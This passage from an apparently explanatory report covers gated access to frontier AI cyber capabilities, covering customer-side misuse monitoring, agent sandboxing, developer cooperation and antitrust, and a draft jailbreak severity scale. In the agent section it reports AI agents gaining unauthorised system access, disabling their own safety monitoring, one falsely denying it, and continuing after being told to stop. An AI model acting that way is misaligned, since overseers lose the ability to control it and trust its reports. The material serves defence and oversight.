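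Amazon has since changed this arrangement. AWS, its cloud division, now calls the June setting a legacy option and offers another in which AWS staff carry out any human review and the developer does not see the content. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged, and eligible customers can ask it to keep none.

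Security teams on Bedrock still need a data retention exemption to join the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic plans to let teams without one apply once its new monitoring system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), is available there. EFS reached Bedrock in November as a public beta, but Anthropic's rules do not make clear whether a beta is enough, so Bedrock customers without an exemption should ask before relying on it.

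Other cloud platforms support all three tiers but add their own steps. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, for example, a company must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location it uses. Access to Mythos through a cloud platform starts about five business days after approval, which is too late for a team responding to a break-in, so teams should set up access before they need it. They should also keep a second supplier, because Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June cut off every customer at once.

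### Keeping the data with the customer

Anthropic announced EFS in September as a way to monitor use over time without holding the data itself. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. When a company uses the full arrangement, it works roughly as follows:

1. The company sets up storage in its own cloud account and protects it with its own encryption keys.
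2. Its requests and answers go into that storage. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor the cloud provider keeps a copy.
3. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic and look for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks, or signs that someone has stolen a login.
4. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a *Safety Case*, an alert that contains no prompts or answers.
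5. The company's own security team collects the alert, looks up the conversations and decides what to do.

Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported on 24 November that EFS had entered public beta. Pogorelec listed it as available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon and Google, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. On Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the monitoring, so the data stays within that provider's environment. Anthropic also temporarily lets eligible customers use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal applications, but it can withdraw this arrangement.

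Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfers. Customers using EFS cannot send large batches of requests for later processing, and those who use their own encryption key cannot make Fable or Mythos return answers in a guaranteed format. EFS does not cover some other features, such as uploading files for repeated use, but the API does not necessarily block them, so a developer could leave a confidential file on Anthropic's servers by mistake.

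Investigating alerts is a larger burden. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* noted that this work now falls to the customer's security team. A bank may do it better than Anthropic could, because the bank's staff know which tests it has authorised and have clearance to read the records. The bank also has good reason to catch a thief or a dishonest employee. But if the security team is misusing the model, the alert goes to the people responsible. Limiting EFS to eligible organisations reduces this risk but does not remove it.

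OpenAI has a similar design, Private Safety Processing, which it previewed on 19 August. Axios's *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule because EFS did not yet exist. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated systems look for patterns across conversations that stay on the customer's infrastructure. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity.

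OpenAI can use that limited signal to decide whether to act against an account, so a dishonest customer cannot simply ignore the alert. But an honest customer could be penalized based on evidence that nobody at OpenAI has read. It can appeal, but it may have to share the confidential conversation to show it did nothing wrong. OpenAI planned to start the rollout in September and publish a technical paper. Until then, outsiders could not verify that the system worked as described, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

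### When an agent uses a person's access

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, often using the login of the person who started it. An agent started by a red-team member can therefore write exploits, and may also be able to reach everything else in that person's account. Forrester warned that coding agents inherit developers' access to source code, sensitive data and cloud credentials, and their permission to run destructive commands.

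Agents sometimes exceed their instructions even when nobody intends harm. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026).

On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation. The cases show that a company should not rely on an agent's instructions, or on the agent's own account of what it did, to keep it within set limits. Two cases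 alone cannot establish how often agents misbehave, because that also depends on how many tasks they completed without trouble.

Suppose the payment company's red team wants an agent to attack a test copy of the payment server on Tuesday. Under the principle of *least privilege*, each user or program gets only the access it needs. The agent should therefore have its own identity and a credential that works only on the test server and expires on Tuesday evening. It should run on an isolated machine whose network settings block every address except the test server's. If the agent found a password for the real payment server, it could not use that password from this machine.

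The written task should name the target, the permitted methods and the point at which to stop. An agent told only to "check whether our payment system is secure" would have to decide for itself whether a supplier's server counts as part of the system. OpenAI built some limits of this kind into dots, its always-on agents for ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer and works with the apps its user connects. Users can set rules for what their dot may do, and a separate check takes place before it acts.

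The company also needs a log of the agent's commands and network connections, stored where the agent cannot change it. The log should identify both the agent and the person who started it, so that investigators can tell a tester's decision from the agent's. Pogorelec notes that EFS can also flag an agent that exploits a flaw to reach an internal database. But the alert may come after the agent has got in, so the company still needs limits that block such attempts.

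Finally, someone has to be able to stop the agent. A typed instruction may not be enough. OpenAI's examples of risks that its monitoring should catch include an agent that continues after its user has told it to stop. The person in charge should be able to cancel the agent's credentials and cut its network connection without its cooperation. Human approval of every step is rarely practical. Forrester pointed out that an agent can finish testing in the time it takes two busy people to schedule a meeting. A company could instead require approval only for the few actions it could not easily undo, such as deleting data or acting on a live system, and rely on automatic limits for the rest.

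OpenAI's contract makes the customer responsible for its approved accounts, with no exception for agents. If the red team's agent went beyond the test server and broke into another company's network, the payment company would be responsible, much as if an employee had done it.

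## Why would competing developers cooperate on access?

Restricted capabilities come with conditions on security, data retention and liability. If a rival developer offered equally good hacking help without these conditions, some customers would switch. A developer that restricts access therefore has good reason to care whether its rivals do the same.

### The racing problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, described the general problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). If several companies are racing to build similar AI systems, and the first to finish gains the most, a company can move up by cutting safety work, which takes time and money. The others then have a reason to cut theirs too. If they all do, they end up in roughly the same order as before, but with more dangerous products.

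Developers face a *collective action problem*. Every company would be better off if they all kept up an acceptable level of safety work, but each expects to gain by doing less. Cooperation requires only that level of safety work, so companies can still compete on everything else.

The argument assumes that coming first brings at least a moderate advantage. Coming first may not help that much, because a latecomer can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Racing is worst when the leading developers are close together. Drug companies also gain from being early, but they rarely race in this way, probably because regulators, courts and customers penalize them for unsafe products.

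AI developers have behaved much as the theory predicts. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking all AI developers to pause training for six months, but none did (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). In February 2026, according to the law firm Cravath (2026), Anthropic dropped its commitment to delay certain potentially dangerous research on its own in cases where it believed it lacked a significant lead. By July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the prevailing view that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

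### A two-developer example

All these cases involve delaying or stopping whole lines of work, which is expensive. Restricting one capability costs much less, and a simple example with invented numbers shows why that matters.

Developers A and B each have a model with a dangerous capability. A developer gains 10 by releasing its model. Each release without a gate (access controls on that capability) makes *both* developers lose 3, because misuse brings a backlash against the whole industry. Suppose first that each developer can only release its model or withhold it.

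- If B withholds, A gets 10 − 3 = 7 by releasing and 0 by withholding.
- If B releases, A gets 10 − 3 − 3 = 4 by releasing and −3 by withholding.

A and B each do better by releasing, whatever the other does. Even a perfectly enforced deal to withhold would leave both worse off, with 0 each instead of 4.

Now suppose the developers can also release the model with a gate. The gate costs a developer 1, for classifiers and vetting, and prevents the misuse completely. Let *s* be the business that an ungated developer takes from a gated rival. The table gives A's payoff first.

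| | B gates | B does not gate |
|---|---|---|
| A gates | 9, 9 | 6 − *s*, 7 + *s* |
| A does not gate | 7 + *s*, 6 − *s* | 4, 4 |

If both developers gate access, A gets 9. Dropping its gate while B keeps its own would give A 7 + *s*, so A keeps the gate as long as *s* is below 2. If *s* is 3, A would get 10 by dropping its gate. B has the same incentive, so both drop their gates and get 4 each instead of 9.

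A developer that withholds the model gives up 10 to avoid 3 of damage, while one that gates a single capability gives up only 1 to avoid the same damage. With controls on single capabilities, a developer may therefore choose restraint out of self-interest, but cooperation then depends on keeping *s* small.

### Trust and repetition

Askell and colleagues also consider how confident each developer is that the other will cooperate. If *p* is that probability, a developer should cooperate when

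*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*,

where *a* is its payoff when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it defects alone and *d* when both defect.

In the table above, *p* makes no difference, because each ungated release does the same damage whatever the other developer does. In practice, a second ungated release probably adds less damage than the first, since attackers already have one tool. If it adds only 1, two ungated developers get 6 each, and a developer that gates alone still gets 6 − *s*. The inequality then reduces to *p* > *s*/2. If *s* is 1, a developer should gate only if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will. If *s* is 1.5, the threshold rises to 75%.

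Repetition helps cooperation, because a developer that drops its gate can expect its rival to respond. In the original table, if *s* is 4, A gains 2 by dropping its gate. But if B drops its own gate at the next release, A gets 4 instead of 9 in that round and every later one. Dropping the gate is worthwhile only if A hardly cares about the future or expects B not to notice. Leading developers released new models every few months in 2026, so they had many chances to respond to each other. Askell and colleagues warn, though, that very rapid progress makes the situation more like a single round. A developer that expected its next model to put it permanently ahead would have little to fear from retaliation.

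### What makes customers switch

Common thresholds reduce *s*. If both developers restrict exploit writing at the same level of capability, a customer turned away by one has no reason to try the other. OpenAI and Anthropic still define their cybersecurity tiers differently. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies accepted a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September. The accord gives them a common baseline for supervising themselves, but a common rule about who may use which capability would have to be much more specific.

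Common thresholds are of little use if one developer's safeguards don't work in practice, so outsiders need to test them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every frontier company give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, much as some banks have supervisors working inside them. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to this without waiting for the others. Such evaluators would mainly raise *p*, because rivals would no longer have to take a company's word for its safeguards.

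Developers can also share reports of misuse. If one developer bans a customer for trying to build ransomware and a competitor never hears of it, the competitor may take on that customer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already exchange reports of distillation attempts, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

Buyers can make a gate profitable. Suppose an ungated developer wins business worth 3 from its gated rival, but loses business worth 1.5 from banks and hospitals that insist on suppliers with gates. Its net gain, *s*, is 1.5, which is below the limit of 2, so both developers keep their gates. A law that punishes ungated releases can have the same effect. In the original example, a fine of 2 would raise the limit on *s* from 2 to 4.

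Competition for staff can also encourage cooperation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says other companies almost always become more interested in a practice after hearing this a few times, though this is his own account of his company's influence. He also concedes that the method works best for the leading developer, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

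False positives raise *s* because an honest security tester whose work keeps triggering the safeguards has a strong reason to leave. The recent reductions in wrongly blocked requests therefore make restraint less annoying for users and easier for developers to sustain.

An open-weight rival without gates damages cooperation more, because it attracts customers from every gated developer and reduces the harm that their gates prevent. In the version of the example where a second ungated release adds only 1, suppose an outsider has already published an equivalent model. By keeping a gate, A then loses 1 + *s* and avoids a loss of only 1, so it should drop the gate however small *s* is.

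Secrecy makes matters worse because developers cannot match a standard they have not seen. In August, the White House reviewed a framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but did not publish it, so a small developer that wanted to restrict access to its model as the leaders did would have had to guess at the rules. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that smaller labs were unhappy, and that critics thought Washington might be quietly deciding who got a head start.

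### Access as something to trade

A developer can offer access to a restricted capability in exchange for a promise. The offer is valuable because the other side cannot easily get the capability elsewhere, and the developer can end the access if the other side breaks its promise.

Suppose *s* is 3, so that each developer would gain 1 by dropping its gate. Suppose also that each gives the other defensive access for as long as both keep their gates, and that each gains 1.5 from this exchange after the costs of providing access. Each then gets 9 + 1.5 = 10.5. A developer that dropped its gate would lose the access and get 10, so both keep their gates.

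Most of the literature on this idea, known as *benefit sharing*, concerns countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to attract governments to a safety agreement by sharing AI resources and technology with those that join. The offer would appeal mainly to countries not at the frontier, but it might also suit leading countries that want a larger share of the world market. Under one proposal in the review, certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, so countries that stayed out would lose some of that trade. In a similar arrangement for access controls, a government might require its developers to gate dangerous capabilities, and in return its hospitals and power companies would get access to a restricted model for defence.

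McGurk, Reuel and Singer (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, argue that the risks of cooperation depend on the area, and in particular on whether working together advances dangerous capabilities, reveals sensitive information or creates opportunities for harm. Direct access to a restricted model could do all of these, since a rival might distil it. A service that returns only suggested patches would be safer to offer, and some safety knowledge is safer still. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that certain safety advances give little competitive edge, and compares them to the aviation safety information that Boeing and Airbus share.

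The value of access also falls quickly. If open-weight models catch up within four to seven months, a government that passed a permanent law in return for one model would soon have made a poor bargain, so it would probably want a promise of future models as well. But after the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it might doubt such a promise. The supplier, in turn, worries that the government will take the access and never enforce the law.

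### Antitrust law

Antitrust law limits what competing companies can agree on. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is also a collective action problem. The companies would all prefer higher prices, but customers benefit from their failure to cooperate, and antitrust law exists to protect that kind of competition. A race to cut safety differs because it harms people who are not party to the sale.

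Much of the legal difficulty comes from *s*, which measures how many customers would move to a developer with fewer restrictions. A court could see an agreement to reduce *s* as an agreement to deny those customers an alternative. A developer runs little legal risk if it reduces *s* by improving its own classifiers rather than by making a deal with its rivals.

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. Some agreements, such as those to limit output, are illegal *per se*, which means that courts do not consider the companies' reasons. Felstead identifies two further concerns, dividing up the market and sharing information. Developers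 might raise the first by agreeing that one would serve banks and the other hospitals, and the second by swapping lists of applicants along with the prices they had offered.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a safety defence for AI, because the harms could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

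Felstead was analysing agreements to pause development, but the same distinctions apply to gates:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who decides when restrictions apply | Moderate, because one developer's test result can still restrict another's product |
| Developers make a formal agreement with each other | High, and possibly illegal per se |
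| A law requires the restriction | Mostly disappears, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The features that make an agreement reliable also make it legally dangerous. Commitments, inspections and penalties all help to prove that an agreement exists.

Shared access controls should be easier to defend under antitrust law than a pause, since the product stays on sale and vetted customers can still get the full capability, but they are not clearly safe from challenge. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that a court might treat a coordinated decision to release new models only to trusted partners at first as a limit on output. The article also describes how uncertainty discourages more modest cooperation. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late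 2024. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation.

The agencies asked for comments in February 2026 on whether to issue new guidance, as a submission from the Mercatus Center notes. Guidance would help, but it would not bind private plaintiffs. On 12 September, Amodei called for developers to coordinate on slowing progress, and the heads of rival companies publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They objected to what they called "collective restraint", not to companies slowing down individually. The plaintiffs have yet to establish that the companies agreed to anything, but the lawsuit shows that even public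 statements can be legally risky.

A bill four members of Congress introduced on 23 July would protect cooperation, including information sharing and coordinated delays, on six kinds of security risk. A company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to address those risks, and it would have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay. The Just Security article, whose writers had advised the bill's sponsors, argues strongly for it. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

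AI companies disagree about how much antitrust relief they need. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's Sam Altman saw no need to wait for one. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts on a panel consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies.

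### Safety as a cover

One of the Chamber's experts argued against an exemption on the grounds that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the AI companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration went further and called the request "moat-digging", Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

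The companies' motives are hard to establish, and the two-developer example suggests that they are a poor test. Both developers earn more when they gate access together, 9 instead of 4, even though the agreement prevents harm, so a profitable agreement can be either honest or dishonest.

The terms of an agreement are more revealing. An agreement made in good faith would cover only capabilities that pass the marginal test, and would lapse when they no longer did. Its members would publish the thresholds, let any developer join, and leave the testing to outsiders. The agreement would not need to mention prices or divide up customers. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) similarly concludes that joint work between AI labs can benefit consumers with the right antitrust procedures, but must not be used to hide practices that harm consumers.

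Self-regulation works better when an outside body can enforce it. Askell and colleagues write that the American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose real penalties.

### Developers outside the agreement

The example has only two developers, but real agreements leave many developers out. In August the Frontier Model Forum's members included no startups, and SpaceXAI was not a member either. If several companies have comparable models and one releases its model without access controls, rivals can distil it and attackers can use it.

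An agreement among some developers can protect only capabilities that nobody outside it has. It is still useful because open-weight models have yet to match the newest closed ones. As new capabilities appear, members could restrict access to those and lift the restrictions on older ones. They might also lengthen their lead by making their models harder to distill.

They could instead ask governments to restrict outsiders, which again raises suspicion about their motives. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics said this could become *regulatory capture*, in which large companies use safety rules to keep smaller competitors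 out.

The example also leaves out harm to the public. Suppose each ungated release causes 20 units of harm to the public, and *s* is 3. Both developers then drop their gates and earn 4 each, while the public loses 40. Neither developer counts that loss, so even a very large public harm would not lead them to cooperate unless a law, a court or their own conscience made them count it.

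## What cooperation have access controls produced so far?

Rival AI developers have used one another's restricted models, tested one another's public ones, exchanged warnings about misuse and begun to agree on how to rate jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic have also jointly announced that they will keep some cryptography findings secret. Restricted access led directly to only two of these efforts, Project Glasswing and the work on rating jailbreaks. None of the cooperation so far publicly ties one developer's restrictions to another's, which is the bargain that would make restraint stable.

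### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic launched Glasswing in April 2026, the partners included three companies that build their own AI models, Google, Microsoft and Amazon (through its cloud division). They were also Anthropic's suppliers, because participants could use Claude Mythos Preview through any of their clouds. The other launch partners were Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks; OpenAI and Meta were not included.

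The partners got a model that nobody could buy, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using it. In return, they were to share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able". That wording gave them wide discretion. If Google found a flaw in its own browser, for example, it could decide that the flaw, or the method it had used to find it, was too sensitive to share. Fortune (2026) reported that the partners would also share what they learned with the wider industry.

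Glasswing partners shared some of their working methods. By late May, according to Anthropic, they had written and exchanged *skills*, which are reusable instructions for Claude to follow in recurring tasks. Anthropic packaged these with two tools of its own. One directs Claude to map a company's code, send out several agents to scan it, sort their findings and write reports. The other identifies the parts of the code an attacker would most likely target. Anthropic offered the package to qualifying customers' security teams for use with its public models, so some of the benefit reached companies outside Glasswing. Cisco published the specification of a system like the one it uses to evaluate security, so that other defenders could build their own.

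Microsoft ran Mythos Preview on CTI-REALM, its own open-source security benchmark, and said publicly that the model was substantially better than earlier ones, as UC Today's *Glasswing* reported. The result was useful advertising for Anthropic, but it was also a competitor's check on a model that most outsiders could not test.

Anthropic had promised to report publicly within 90 days, by early July, on what it had learned and which flaws partners had fixed. The closest thing to that report was an "initial update" published on 22 May, about halfway through the period. It gave totals for the flaws found, examples from a few partners, and advice to software makers to release patches faster. It left out most of the technical detail because the industry's convention is to wait 90 days after finding a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch comes out, before describing it. Anthropic had also said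 it might make recommendations on standards for regulated industries, but the update did not discuss them.

More details have come out slowly since then. The security company VulnCheck calculated that five months after the launch, Anthropic had listed only about a tenth of its announced findings in its public disclosure ledger. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how much the partners gained from working together and how much each would have gained by scanning its own code alone.

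Glasswing would not have existed without restricted access. In May, Anthropic thought that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release, so the alternative to restricted access was not sharing the model at all. Scarcity also made companies want to join. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

In Glasswing, Anthropic acted more like a supplier to its rivals than a party to an agreement between equals. It chose the members and set the terms, which, as published, did not require Google or Microsoft to restrict their own models. At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be the best home for such projects. So far Anthropic has kept control and has folded Glasswing into its own verification programme.

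### A common scale for jailbreaks

Developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was, which became a problem in June when a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards led to the model's suspension. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Amazon's researchers had found the bypass, and according to Cybersecurity Dive, Amazon had warned the government about it.

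Soon afterwards, Anthropic published an early draft called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It has five levels, from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. It scores 4 if the model produces work at the level of an expert or makes experts much faster. If it scores 0, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the other criteria don't matter.
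- **Breadth** is how many different targets and kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort an attacker who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack. A single prompt that works on the first or second try scores high.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. It gets full marks if it is already public, and 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

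The four scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, or if a narrow jailbreak has produced something dangerous in itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

In a hypothetical case, a tester spends four months finding a prompt that gets a public model to write exploits for several kinds of flaws in web software. The exploits are as good as an expert's, no other available model can write them, and the prompt works on the first try. She reports it privately. Two weeks later, someone else posts the same prompt online. The next spring, a company releases an open-weight model that writes equally good exploits for anyone who asks.

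| Criterion | Private report | Prompt posted online | Equal open-weight model available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth | High | High | Not needed |
| Ease of weaponisation | High | High | Not needed |
| Discoverability | 0 | Full marks | Not needed |
| Result | Serious, even with a 0 for discoverability | Higher total | CJS-0 |

The prompt and the model's answers are the same in all three columns. Anthropic illustrates this point with Log4Shell, a well-known flaw in logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any tool could detect it, would have been serious. Every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. Capability gain therefore serves the same purpose as the marginal test does when a developer decides what to restrict.

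The scale has some weaknesses. A criminal group might spend months finding a jailbreak and then use it in secret. A reviewer who learned of it from someone else would give it a low score for discoverability, even though the people most likely to misuse it already had it. Reviewers might also disagree about which rival tools are "widely available", and the developer whose safeguards have failed has an interest in defining the term broadly.

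Adam Gleave, who leads the safety organisation FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to his organisation's reports but dispute how severe the problems are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act. A common scale could help with disputes about severity, but it would not oblige anyone to fix the problems. Anthropic has made its own promise to begin temporary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

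The scale has since moved beyond Anthropic and its partners. Ferreira (2026) reported on 10 November, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading developers, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. CVSS is the standard severity score for software flaws. The proposed system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's criteria. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all belong to the Forum, so its proposal probably grew out of their draft. OpenAI and Meta are also members, which improves the scale's chance of becoming an industry standard, though it is still only a proposal.

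Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from software security's experience with such scores over about two decades. A CVSS score measures how severe a flaw is but not how likely attackers are to use it, so security teams now often consult a separate score, EPSS, which estimates that likelihood. Anthropic's draft combines severity and likelihood in one number. This is simpler, but a dangerous jailbreak that is hard to find could get the same total as a milder one that is widely known.

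This cooperation also depended on access controls. Glasswing had already brought the companies together, and a jailbreak matters more when it gives the public a capability the developer has reserved for vetted users.

### The cross-evaluation of 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated on testing before either had a trusted access programme. In early summer 2025, each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards for the other's testers so they could study how the models themselves behaved.

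Anthropic mainly used simulated situations to test whether the models flattered users, helped with misuse, tried to avoid being shut down, or undermined human oversight. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied more readily with clearly harmful requests than the Claude models did. The reasoning model o3 did about as well as Anthropic's own models, or better, in most of the tests. Every model except o3 had at least some trouble with flattery.

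OpenAI tested whether the Claude models followed the right instructions when developers and users gave conflicting ones, how well they resisted jailbreaks, how often they made up facts, and whether they schemed. The Claude models handled conflicting instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. They declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions on the test for made-up facts. OpenAI's reasoning models answered far more but also got more wrong.

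Both companies published results that were unflattering to their own products, which is some evidence that the exercise was sincere. The comparisons are rough, because each company designed its tests with its own models in mind and knew those models better. The companies called the exercise a pilot and do not seem to have published a second round.

The exercise required a form of access control, since each developer had to loosen its safeguards for one group of testers while keeping them in place for the public. But it did not involve any capability withheld from customers. The companies also kept safety testing separate from their commercial rivalry. That summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary API access to Claude, alleging a breach of its terms, but said OpenAI could still have access for safety evaluations.

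### What members of the Frontier Model Forum share

In March 2025, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from frontier models. The Forum had spent about a year working out the agreement's scope with its members' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

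The agreement covers three kinds of information that members can share. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists them as vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data; threats, such as who might be attacking a model and how; and "capabilities of concern", including help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. Suppose a criminal uses a new jailbreak to get ransomware out of one member's model. The member shares information when it describes the jailbreak to the other members, who can then check their own safeguards. It reports the incident when it tells a regulator what happened, and it responds to the incident by closing the account and limiting the damage. The Forum's agreement is about information sharing, so a member that learns of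 a jailbreak this way still decides for itself what to do.

The Frontier Model Forum's research has become more closely concerned with access. Its *Publications* page lists papers from 2025 on risk thresholds, biological safety, safeguards and outside assessments. In 2026, the Forum added briefs on distillation and the security of AI agents, and a technical report on advanced cyber risks. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the technical report, notes that every member's safety framework treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that setting thresholds for them is difficult.

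Distillation gives the members a strong common interest, because an openly released copy of one member's model could make all the members' restrictions on the same capability less useful. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026), who runs the Forum, warned a congressional subcommittee about such copies in June. Meserole wanted the government to build on existing information-sharing channels and to explain what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law.

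The Forum has also allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations. The results of the information sharing are harder to judge because members use a private channel, so outsiders cannot see how often a warning from one member has led another to fix a safeguard or ban a customer. Members have good reason to keep the channel private, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers.

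The members signed this agreement more than ten months before OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber, so restricted access did not make it possible. Restricted access may have made the agreement more valuable, because a developer that reserves exploit writing for vetted customers has more reason to learn about a technique that unlocks it in a rival's model.

### The December statement on cryptography

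On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had found the weaknesses in the preceding months while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the US government. They did not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

The companies jointly announced the same restrictions. Each has limited access to its findings and tightened security around its most capable models. Neither will publish its methods or exactly when it made the discoveries, probably because these details would help others judge how hard such weaknesses are to find. The companies are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards will apply to internal and commercial models, so they may limit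 the companies' employees as well as customers.

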